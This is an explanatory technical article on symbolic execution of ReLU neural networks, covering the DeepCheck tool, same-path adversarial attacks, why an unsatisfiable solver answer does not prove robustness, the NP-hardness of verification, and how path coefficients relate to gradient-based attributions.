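# Symbolic execution of neural networks: finding adversarial inputs and attributing decisions to input features

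## Neural networks, adversarial examples and symbolic execution

Symbolic execution is a method of program analysis that runs a program with unknowns in place of some of the inputs and collects the conditions under which the program takes each possible path. Software engineers have used it since the 1970s to look for bugs. Since 2018, a small body of research has applied it to neural networks, chiefly to classifiers, which assign a label to an image or a piece of text. Researchers rewrite a trained network as an ordinary program with if-else branches, then use that program to compute which small changes to an input would change its label and how much each part of the input contributed to the original label. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepCheck, a tool that does both.

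### A classifier made of ReLU units

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Much of the work on symbolic execution of neural networks uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its features are the grey values of 784 pixels (28 rows of 28), and its labels are the digits 0 to 9.

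A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron with inputs v1 to vp, weights w1 to wp and bias b outputs ReLU(w1·v1 + … + wp·vp + b). Training sets the weights and biases, so they are constants by the time symbolic execution is applied.

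Many classifiers finish with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax leaves the order of the scores as it was, so Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, drop it and analyse the scores themselves. Their code for a single neuron amounts to this:

```
total = 0
for j in range(p):
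    total = total + w[j] * v[j]
total = total + b
if total > 0:
    output = total
else:
    output = 0
```

The loop computes the weighted sum, and the if-else applies the ReLU. A program that runs such a block for every neuron, layer by layer, computes exactly the same scores as the network on every input.

When the total is exactly zero, both branches output zero, so the scores are the same whichever branch handles that case. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) uses the same correspondence in the other direction, to build networks that carry out a chosen algorithm. A ReLU network can reproduce an if-else only when the two branches meet without a jump at the switching point, as they do here at zero.

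### Adversarial examples and attributions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by a stated measure, so that the network gives it a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it too. The problem is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for simple spam filters back to 2004.

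"Slightly" needs a measure, and the choice matters a good deal here. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes three in wide use, of which symbolic execution mostly needs two. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning a single black pixel white gives an L0 distance of 1 and an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 784 and an L-infinity distance of only 0.01. A person would probably notice the white dot and miss the brightening, so an attack that is tiny by the L0 measure need not be invisible. (The third measure, L2, is ordinary straight-line distance.)

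Most methods for finding adversarial examples use the gradient of a score to choose the direction in which to change the input. The gradient at a given input is the list of the score's partial derivatives, one for each feature. Each derivative gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly.

Computing a gradient directly requires knowledge of the network's internals, and NIST classifies attacks by how much of this knowledge the adversary has. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the adversary can at most submit queries and see the predictions. Symbolic execution is a white-box method because it needs every weight and bias, though it does not need the training data. An outsider attacking a commercial service is therefore unlikely to use it, but it suits a developer who wants to know how the network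 would fare against a worst-case adversary.

An attribution is a score for each input feature that says how much the feature contributed to the network's output. Some methods change one feature at a time, rerun the network and measure how much the output changes, which is slow when there are many features. Others compute all the scores from the gradient in one forward and one backward pass. A third group fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, such as the linear model used by the well-known method LIME. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, object that the results of popular attribution methods are easy to understand but not closely tied to what the network actually computes. They favour symbolic execution because it recovers the network's own arithmetic. An exact account of that arithmetic may still explain a decision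 poorly, and only tests can show whether it does.

### Symbolic execution of an ordinary program

The method is easiest to follow on a program that has nothing to do with neural networks:

```
y = 2 * x + 1
if y > 10: print("high")
else:      print("low")
```

A normal run needs a number for x, while a symbolic run uses a symbolic variable X. After the first line, y holds the expression 2X + 1. At the if, the test becomes 2X + 1 > 10. Because X is unknown, the test could be true or false, so the execution splits in two. One copy prints "high" and records the condition 2X + 1 > 10, and the other prints "low" and records 2X + 1 ≤ 10. These are called path conditions. In a longer program, each branch that could go either way adds one clause to the path condition, and an input follows the path exactly when it satisfies all the clauses.

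King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, named the path condition and set out these rules for a toy programming language. The only test the language allowed was whether an arithmetic expression is non-negative, which is nearly the same test that a ReLU applies to its input.

Path conditions become useful with a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or reports that none exist. For 2X + 1 > 10, a solver might return X = 5, which shows that the condition is satisfiable, and running the program on 5 does print "high". If X must also lie between 0 and 4, the solver reports that the combined condition is unsatisfiable, because the program prints "high" only if X exceeds 4.5. This result covers every value between 0 and 4 at once, so it gives a stronger guarantee than any number of test runs. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni,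 Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a security tool that has to rule out any backdoor around a program's authentication, where trying random inputs would never be enough.

The number of paths limits symbolic execution. According to *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, a review of the field, this number usually grows exponentially with the number of branches in the code, and a loop whose end depends on an unknown input can produce infinitely many paths. Solvers also fail on some formulas, especially non-linear ones, in which unknowns are multiplied together.

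Concolic testing eases both difficulties by starting from a concrete run. Sen, Marinov and Agha explain in *CUTE* that the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic". When the three-line program runs on x = 2, y is 5 and the program prints "low". During the run, the tool records the condition that this path imposes on X, which is 2X + 1 ≤ 10. It then negates the condition, uses the solver to find a value satisfying 2X + 1 > 10, in this case 5, and runs the program on 5, which takes the other branch. If a formula is too hard for the solver, the tool can replace some of the unknowns with their values from the concrete run, but it may then miss some paths.

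Larson and Austin, whom Sen and colleagues credit with the first combination of concrete and symbolic execution, kept the recorded path unchanged and asked the solver whether another input following it would make the program fail. Research on neural networks has used both this approach and the negation of path conditions.

### A network as a program with very many paths

Schlüter and Nolte work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, a layer of four ReLU units, a layer of three, and one output, so its program contains seven if statements. Take the input a = 3, b = 1. The four totals in the first layer are:

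- a + 2b = 5
- a − 2b = 1
- −a − 2b = −5
- −a + 2b = −1

The units with totals 5 and 1 are on, which means they output their totals. The other two are off and output 0. In the next layer, one unit adds the four outputs and subtracts 2, which gives 4, so it is on. The other two units total −1 and −6, so they are off. The final output is −1 times the output of the unit that is on, plus 3 times the output of each unit that is off, or −1 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 0 = −4.

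In the same run with symbolic inputs, the active unit in the second layer holds (a + 2b) + (a − 2b) − 2 = 2a − 2, so the output is 2 − 2a. The path condition reduces to four inequalities: a + 2b > 0, a − 2b > 0, 2a − 2 > 0 and a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0. (The tests in the other three units are redundant because they follow from these or hold for any input.) Every input that satisfies the four inequalities takes the same path and gives an output of exactly 2 − 2a.

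An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off, and it corresponds to one execution path. All inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. Inside a linear region, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has.

ReLU networks suit symbolic execution because each unit is a branch with a simple test, and between branches the program only multiplies by constants and adds. The loop in the neuron's code runs a fixed number of times, so the program cannot have the infinite paths that make ordinary software hard to execute symbolically. The same approach works for other piecewise-linear components, such as the max-pooling step in image networks, but not for smooth curved activation functions, because no finite set of branches reproduces them exactly.

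Gopinath and colleagues listed three obstacles to the symbolic execution of neural networks: the networks typically contain no explicit branching, are highly non-linear, and are far too large for existing symbolic tools. Treating each ReLU as an if-else supplies the branches. It also deals with the non-linearity as long as the analysis stays on one path, because every condition on that path is a linear inequality that standard solvers can handle.

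Scale is the hardest problem. Seven units allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of on and off, but most are contradictory, and the decision tree for Schlüter and Nolte's small network has only 13 leaves. A hundred units allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Many of these are contradictory too, but theoretical and practical studies suggest that the number remaining still grows exponentially, and Schlüter and Nolte conclude that listing all the linear regions is infeasible for most networks of interest.

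DeepCheck avoids the list by following only the paths that particular inputs take, and it leaves only a few features unknown (one or two pixels in the image experiments). Even so, Gopinath and colleagues report that building the path condition for a single path with ordinary concolic execution could take considerable time. A condition with just one unknown could be difficult for a modern solver because the formulas, though simple in content, were very long. They had to simplify the conditions before passing them to the solver.

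### Two tools from 2018

Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu of Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus, and Kaiyuan Wang, Mengshi Zhang and Sarfraz Khurshid of the University of Texas at Austin, released the DeepCheck preprint in July 2018. Conference papers followed in 2019. *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks*, by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues, summarised the method in two pages. İsmet Burak Kadron joined them for a full-length version, which added a network that classifies film reviews.

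Sun, Wu and colleagues, a group at Oxford and Liverpool, described a related tool, DeepConcolic, in the May 2018 preprint *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge it as independent and concurrent work. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, credits the Oxford and Liverpool group with bringing concolic testing to neural networks.

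Sun and colleagues list DeepCover as a predecessor of their tool. DeepCover already generated test inputs by symbolic execution with a solver for linear arithmetic. The DeepCheck preprint's claim that symbolic execution of neural networks is a new idea therefore holds best for its particular combination of translation into a program, attribution scores, and attacks on one or two pixels.

The two tools also differ in a way that Larson and Austin's work introduced in ordinary software testing. DeepConcolic looks for inputs that activate chosen neurons or otherwise exercise new behaviour, then checks whether any are adversarial. DeepCheck keeps the original input's activation pattern fixed and uses the solver to look for an input that follows the same path but receives a different label.

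## What can be proved about attacks along one execution path

DeepCheck starts its search for an attack from an ordinary run of the network. It takes an image that already has a label, replaces t of the pixels with symbolic variables X1 to Xt, and leaves every other pixel at its original value. Then it executes the program along the path that the original image takes. Every quantity on that path comes out as a constant plus a coefficient times each unknown. In the 2018 preprint, Gopinath and colleagues build three conditions from these expressions and pass them together to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver:

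- The path condition keeps each ReLU unit in its original state. A unit's total has the form B + C1·X1 + … + Ct·Xt. It must stay above 0 if the unit was on, and at or below 0 if the unit was off.
- The label condition makes a different label win. To turn a 3 into an 8, the expression for the score of 8 must exceed the expressions for the other nine scores.
- The range condition keeps each unknown between the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take.

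A solution gives values for the t pixels that change the image's label but keep its original activation pattern. This is a same-path attack, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on the modified image. When t is 1 and a solution exists, the pixel is attackable.

Each query is for one target label, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine queries to cover every possible mistake. The 2019 paper by Gopinath and colleagues gives the formula without the range condition, so solving it as written could produce a pixel value that no image can have.

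Many clauses of the path condition drop out before the solver sees them. A unit that is off passes on a coefficient of 0 for every unknown. If all the coefficients in a later unit's total are 0, the clause compares a constant with 0, and the original image has already satisfied it. (The coefficients in the expressions for the scores have a second use in DeepCheck, as attributions.)

### From intervals to linear programmes

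With one unknown pixel X, every clause compares b + c·X with 0, for some constants b and c. The clause b + c·X > 0 means X > −b/c if c is positive and X < −b/c if c is negative. In both cases the values of X that satisfy the clause form a half-line, and the same is true of a clause with ≤.

The values that satisfy the whole query are those in the overlap of these half-lines, which runs from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. If the largest lower limit is less than the smallest upper limit, every value between them is an attack. If the two are equal, at most one value is left. Finding the overlap takes one pass over the units and in principle doesn't require a general solver.

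Each clause restricts the unknowns to the region on one side of a flat boundary. This region is a half-plane when there are two unknowns and a half-space when there are t. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) uses this fact to describe a linear region as a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Finding a point that satisfies a list of clauses is a linear programming problem, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the size of the list. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions about networks with no activation function are also linear programmes. The same is true of a ReLU network as long as its input stays on one path.

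Before DeepCheck, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) exploited this in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* by restricting the search for adversarial examples to the linear region around an image. They let every pixel change and minimised the largest change to any one pixel. To save time, they started with only the equations and added an inequality when the current solution violated it. This cut the time per image on an MNIST network from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

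MNIST stores grey values as whole numbers, and rounding the solver's fractions often undid the attack. The researchers therefore required the new label to win by a fixed margin when they generated examples for retraining.

Numerical problems matter more when the solver finds no solution, because someone might offer that result as proof that no attack exists along the path. Gopinath and colleagues mention linear programming as an alternative to Z3, but warn that linear solvers may behave unexpectedly when no solution exists and can give unsound results because of overflow.

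### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show what the query can miss. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and two labels:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2 - 0.5)
score A = h1
score B = 3*h2 + 0.2
```

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the original input is x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.3. The first unit's total is 0.6, so it is on. The second unit's total is −0.2, so it is off. Score A is 0.6, score B is 0.2, and the label is A.

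Make x1 symbolic and keep x2 at 0.3. The conditions are:

- X1 > 0, to keep the first unit on
- −0.2 ≤ 0, to keep the second unit off (always true, so it drops out)
- X1 < 0.2, to make B's score exceed A's
- 0 ≤ X1 ≤ 1, the allowed range

They overlap for x1 strictly between 0 and 0.2, and any value in that interval is a same-path attack. For instance, x1 = 0.1 gives scores of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. Setting x1 to exactly 0 also gives label B, but the query excludes this input because the first unit's total is no longer positive and the program takes the other branch.

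Now make x2 symbolic and keep x1 at 0.6:

- 0.6 > 0, to keep the first unit on (always true)
- X2 ≤ 0.5, to keep the second unit off
- 0.6 < 0.2, to make B's score exceed A's (always false)
- 0 ≤ X2 ≤ 1, the allowed range

The third condition fails whatever X2 is, so the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable. It fails because the second unit is off along this path and x2 has a coefficient of 0 in both scores, so changing x2 does not affect either score.

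When x2 rises above 0.5, however, the second unit switches on. Score B becomes 3·(x2 − 0.5) + 0.2, or 3·x2 − 1.3, which exceeds 0.6 once x2 passes 1.9/3, about 0.633. At x2 = 0.7, for example, the scores are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Changing x2 alone can therefore flip the label, and the change needed is a little over 0.33, smaller than the change of a little over 0.4 that the solver found for x1.

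### What an unsatisfiable answer covers

In the 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such an answer. They write that if the solver finds no solution, "this is a proof of the robustness of the network to adversarial perturbations" of t input features. They also list formal guarantees among the tool's benefits. The query on x2 is a counterexample to their claim, because it has no solution with t = 1, yet changing x2 alone still flips the label.

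An unsatisfiable result from the solver proves only that changing the chosen features alone cannot produce the target label while the input stays on the original path. In the example, every input with x1 = 0.6 and x2 from 0 to 0.5 gets label A. The proof does not cover x2 above 0.5 or any change in x1.

What can be proved depends as much on the choice of features as on the path. To rule out every one-pixel attack on an MNIST image, even on the original path alone, the solver must return "unsatisfiable" for each of the 784 pixels with each of the nine wrong labels. Ruling out two-pixel attacks requires checking 306,936 pairs of pixels. Even then, the result would apply only to that image, while the sentence in the 2019 paper is about the network.

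Bastani and colleagues were more careful about the same restriction. They call the distance they compute an over-estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a closer one may lie in another region. The error can be large. In the two-input network with both inputs free, a same-path attack has to lower x1 by more than 0.4, while an attack that may leave the path can lower x1 and raise x2 by just over 0.25 each. At x1 = 0.34 and x2 = 0.56, for example, the scores are 0.34 for A and 0.38 for B. The restricted search therefore makes the network look considerably safer than it is. Katz, Barrett and colleagues also described this limit in *Reluplex* (2017), before DeepCheck appeared. They wrote that fixing every ReLU makes the problem convex, but that one then verifies only an approximation of the property one cares about.

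Checking a single path is enough when the permitted change is too small to switch any unit, because every permitted input is then on the original path and an unsatisfiable answer covers all of them. This condition can be checked in advance using the input's margin, which *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* defines as the largest radius at which a ball around the input still fits inside its linear region. In the example, the nearest boundary is x2 = 0.5, so the margin is 0.2. On the original path, B wins only when x1 is below 0.2. A change of at most 0.2 leaves x1 at 0.4 or more, so changing either input or both by up to 0.2 cannot flip the label. For changes between 0.2 and 0.25, the network is still robust, but proving it requires checking the second path too.

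The test is even simpler for a single pixel. The path condition gives an interval of values for that pixel, and if the interval contains the pixel's whole allowed range, no value of the pixel leads to another path. The interval for x1 contains every allowed value except 0. The interval for x2 stops at 0.5, halfway along its range. If a tool printed this interval next to the word "unsatisfiable", its user could see how much of the range the proof covers.

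Measured margins are small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, computed the straight-line distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary in fully connected networks at various stages of training on MNIST. The average distance was roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, and results were similar for training and test images. For a network with 64 units, one of the sizes they tested, that is between 0.006 and 0.023. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 moves an image much farther, a distance of 0.28, so it may cross a boundary, depending on the direction. Because the average distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units, a guarantee for one region generally covers smaller changes to the input in larger networks.

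Hanin and Rolnick suggest that this distance is a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. This may be a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is not a guarantee. The attack on x1 changes the label without leaving the region, and so do all of DeepCheck's attacks on MNIST images.

### Covering every path

A guarantee without the restriction to one path has to deal with every activation pattern that the permitted inputs can produce. The two-input network has two units and therefore 2² = 4 patterns, few enough to write out:

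| First unit | Second unit | Inputs on this path | Score A | Score B | B wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0.5 | x1 | 0.2 | x1 < 0.2 |
| on | on | x1 > 0, x2 > 0.5 | x1 | 3·x2 − 1.3 | x1 < 3·x2 − 1.3 |
| off | off | x1 = 0, x2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | always |
| off | on | x1 = 0, x2 > 0.5 | 0 | 3·x2 − 1.3 | always |

DeepCheck's query on the original input covers only the first row. The four rows together describe the network completely, and each is a linear programme of the same kind.

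Checking every path is hard because a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ of them. Katz and colleagues observe that a general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may split the problem into 2ⁿ parts, in practice as well as in theory. Their networks, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 units each, so 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰. Their solver, Reluplex, belongs to a family that covers all paths while trying to split on as few units as possible.

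Probably no method can avoid the explosion for every network. In an appendix, Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The search for an adversarial example within a given L-infinity distance has this form. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, with a suitable certificate, is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

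The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Katz's construction has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not r" as 1 − r. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

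y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. The network's output is the sum of the y values, so with m clauses it equals m exactly when every clause holds. A fast algorithm for deciding whether some input makes the output m would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

The proof must also rule out fractional inputs. If every variable is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every y is 1, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to confine each input x to values near 0 or 1 by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, lie between 0 and ε, but every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed this error and repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds. One requirement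 that works is ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½, because the left side is the distance from x to ½, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they had not shown that an input with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the problem to a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time and, if it has a solution, always has one of manageable size. The hard part is therefore choosing the right pattern. DeepCheck takes the pattern from the original image, so its query is easy to solve, but an unsatisfiable answer rules out only inputs with that pattern.

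Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes easy if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of activation patterns.

### How many paths there really are

These results concern the worst case, in which many inputs may change at once. An attack on one or two pixels is a much smaller problem. When only t pixels can change, the network in effect has t inputs, and most of the 2ⁿ patterns cannot occur.

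When only one pixel varies, a network with three hidden layers of ten units, about the size of the one DeepCheck analyses, has at most 11³ = 1,331 paths, compared with 2³⁰ (about a billion) on/off combinations of its 30 units. Each total in the first layer is a linear function of the pixel, so it crosses zero at most once, and the ten units divide the pixel's range into at most 11 intervals. Within each interval, the second layer's totals are also linear, so they divide it into at most 11 pieces, and the third layer divides each piece in the same way. When two pixels vary, the limit is 56³ = 175,616, because ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces.

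Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that with d free inputs and k hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows no faster than n to the power k·d. Going through all the regions takes roughly that long, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT cannot be solved much faster than by exponential search). Even with one free input, deciding whether the output can ever be positive is NP-hard if the number of layers may grow.

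In a known construction, a deep network with 3n + 4 units computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units are enough for about a million teeth along a single line. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise to the network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

Their main result is that ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the sawtooth. In a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. To create many regions, a unit's total would have to cross zero many times along the line, which rarely happens with random weights. In networks trained on MNIST, the number of regions along a line started out almost equal to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. The theorem covers any fixed line, including one that varies a single pixel. The measurements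 on trained networks used lines through the origin and a training image, so they are only suggestive for one-pixel changes.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a follow-up, extends the count to more dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish regions that share an activation pattern from regions that share a linear function, since neighbouring patterns occasionally give the same function, but the two counts are usually very close. In planes through the origin and two training images, the number of regions was about half the square of the number of units, and it again changed little during training.

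For the network with 30 units, these averages come to about 30 paths for one pixel and 450 for two. A proof that covers every path for one pixel should therefore be easily feasible. The procedure would start at the pixel's original value, compute the interval on which the path stays the same, step just beyond its end, record the new path, and continue until it has covered the pixel's whole range. Each interval needs the same comparison of scores that DeepCheck already makes. In the two-input example, the line along x2 crosses only two regions, and checking the second one finds the attack.

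The savings disappear when all pixels are free. If there are at least as many units as inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's average bound is roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. With fewer units than inputs, such as 30 units and 784 pixels, the bound is 2ⁿ for n units, the same as the worst case. This applies to an attack that slightly brightens the whole image, but not to an attack on one pixel.

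It is uncertain how far the encouraging averages extend to large networks. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that earlier empirical studies of linear regions looked only at small networks. The sawtooth is fragile under weight noise, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification stays hard even when the weights are slightly noisy.

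## What can be proved about attributions read from one execution path

DeepCheck uses a pixel's multiplier in the linear expression for a label's score to measure how much the pixel contributed to that label. Computing the multiplier doesn't require a constraint solver.

Gopinath and colleagues compute the multipliers during an ordinary run. Every number in the program carries an array with one entry per input feature. The array for feature xj starts with a 1 in position j and a 0 everywhere else. Each neuron then combines the arrays of the previous layer using the same weights that it applies to their values:

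```
total = 0
coef = [0, 0, ..., 0]
for k in range(p):
    total = total + w[k] * v[k]
    coef = coef + w[k] * c[k]
total = total + b
if total > 0:
    output = total
    output_coef = coef
else:
    output = 0
    output_coef = [0, 0, ..., 0]
```

Here v[k] is the output of neuron k in the previous layer, c[k] is its array, and the operations on arrays work entry by entry. A unit that is off passes on an array of zeros. The bias b goes into the total but not into the array.

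At the end of the run, the score yi of label i has the form

yi = Ci1·x1 + … + Cin·xn + Bi

The array supplies the path coefficients Ci1 to Cin. The constant Bi is the total contribution of the biases. The 2018 preprint omits Bi from this expression, but Gopinath and colleagues include it in the full-length paper.

### The coefficient as a sum over routes

The same coefficient also has a closed formula:

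Cij = Σ(p in Paths(i, j)) Π(e in Edges(p)) w(e)

Each p is a chain of connections that leads from feature j through one neuron per layer to the score of label i. Calling this chain a "route" avoids confusion with an execution path, which involves all the units at once. Each e is one connection on the route, and w(e) is its weight. Π multiplies the weights along one route, and Σ adds the products of all the routes.

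A route counts only if all its hidden units are on. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) include this condition in the formula by multiplying each route's product by 1 for every unit that is on and by 0 for every unit that is off. Their version also covers the constant, by carrying each bias along the routes from its neuron to the output.

Schlüter and Nolte's small network, whose output was 2 − 2a on the execution path for a = 3, b = 1, provides a quick check. Two routes lead from a to the output through units that are on. Each has the product 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, and these add up to −2, the coefficient of a. The two routes from b have the products 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2 and (−2) × 1 × (−1) = 2, which add up to 0, so the coefficient of b is 0.

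A coefficient of zero can therefore mean that an input's effects along different routes cancel. Lim and colleagues consider this a flaw in explanations read from the complete linear expression. In their example, one input raises the output along one route and lowers it by the same amount along another, so its coefficient is zero. They instead score selected groups of units separately.

In DeepCheck's network for digits, 1,000 routes lead from each pixel to each score. The arrays give the sum without listing them.

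### Why the coefficient is the gradient

Suppose that no unit's total is exactly zero at the original input. The totals vary continuously with the input, so a small enough change leaves the sign of every total the same. The activation pattern is then unchanged, and the linear expression keeps the same coefficients and constant. If only xj changes, by a small nonzero amount d, then yi changes by exactly Cij·d. The ratio of the two changes is Cij for every such d, so Cij is the partial derivative of yi with respect to xj.

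The exception is an input at which some total is exactly zero, because two regions may meet there and the derivative may not exist. DeepCheck's program then takes the "off" branch, and gradient software often does the same by setting ReLU's derivative at zero to 0.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) writes the gradient of a ReLU network as a product of the layers' weight matrices and on/off masks. DeepCheck multiplies these matrices starting from the input, while backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the output. Both orders give the same result, but for one score of the digit network, starting from the output takes about 8,000 multiplications. Starting from the input takes about 165,000, even if the program simply copies the first layer's weights into the arrays.

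DeepCheck turns the coefficients for the predicted label into three importance scores:

- abs is the absolute value of the coefficient. It matches a gradient saliency map, which shows how strongly the score reacts to each pixel in either direction.
- co is the coefficient with its sign, which is the ordinary gradient.
- coi is the coefficient times the input value. This is "gradient times input", an attribution that goes back to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016).

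DeepCheck ranks pixels from highest score to lowest, so the sign of a pixel's coefficient can greatly affect its rank. For one image of a 3, the preprint lists pixel 415 fourth by abs, with a score of 0.986. The pixel is not among the top pixels by co, even though some of those have scores below 0.986, so its coefficient must be negative.

DeepCheck offers no new attribution method. Gopinath and colleagues write that the coefficient "precisely corresponds" to the partial derivative and that any existing gradient-based method could pick out the important inputs. They say they use the coefficients because symbolic execution produces them anyway.

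Symbolic execution produces a path condition, which defines the region of inputs where the attribution is exact. A gradient alone does not show how far its rates of change hold. The constant terms also make it possible to calculate how much a pixel must change to alter the label. If the predicted label's score exceeds another label's by L, and the pixel's coefficients for the two labels differ by D, the pixel must change by more than L/D, in the direction that shrinks the gap, for the other label to score higher. The attack query checks whether such a change fits within the region and the allowed range.

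The identity with the gradient depends on the network being piecewise linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related result for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, which contain smooth nonlinear functions. For a given input, a matrix reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Computing this matrix requires excluding some operations from the differentiation, because the ordinary matrix of derivatives does not reproduce the output.

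### The scores in the two-input network

The two-input network from the discussion of attacks has score A = ReLU(x1) and score B = 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.5) + 0.2. At the original input, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3, the arrays develop as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| First unit (on) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second unit (off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
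| Score A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Score B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For score A, abs and co are both 1 for x1, and coi is 0.6. All three are 0 for x2, yet raising x2 alone to 0.7 changes the label from A to B.

The attribution misses x2's influence partly because score A does not contain x2 on any path, so no attribution of score A alone could reveal it. Attributing score B does not reveal it at this input either, because the unit that connects x2 to score B is off.

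No formula that uses only the original path can determine whether x2 can change the label. Changing the weight 3 in score B to 0 makes score B always 0.2, and x2 can then never change the label. But on the original path, the original and altered networks have the same coefficients, constants and path conditions. Any score computed from that path alone is therefore the same for both, even though x2 decides the label in the original network. This holds for every local attribution, meaning one that depends only on the network's behaviour near the input.

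### Three more limits of the scores

All three attribution scores describe the output of a single label, but the decision depends on that label's lead over the others. Take x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.6, where both units are on. Score A is 0.6 and score B is 0.5. For score A, x2 again gets zero attribution, but A's lead over B is x1 − 3·x2 + 1.3, so raising x2 by just over 0.033 flips the label. The opposite error is also possible. A pixel that raises two labels' scores at the same rate can have a high abs, but changing it cannot make one score overtake the other on that path.

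This limit is common to many gradient methods. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also defines gradient times input for the score of one target label. The limit is easy to avoid, because subtracting one label's array from another's gives the coefficients of the lead. DeepCheck already compares label scores this way in its attack query, but not in its importance scores.

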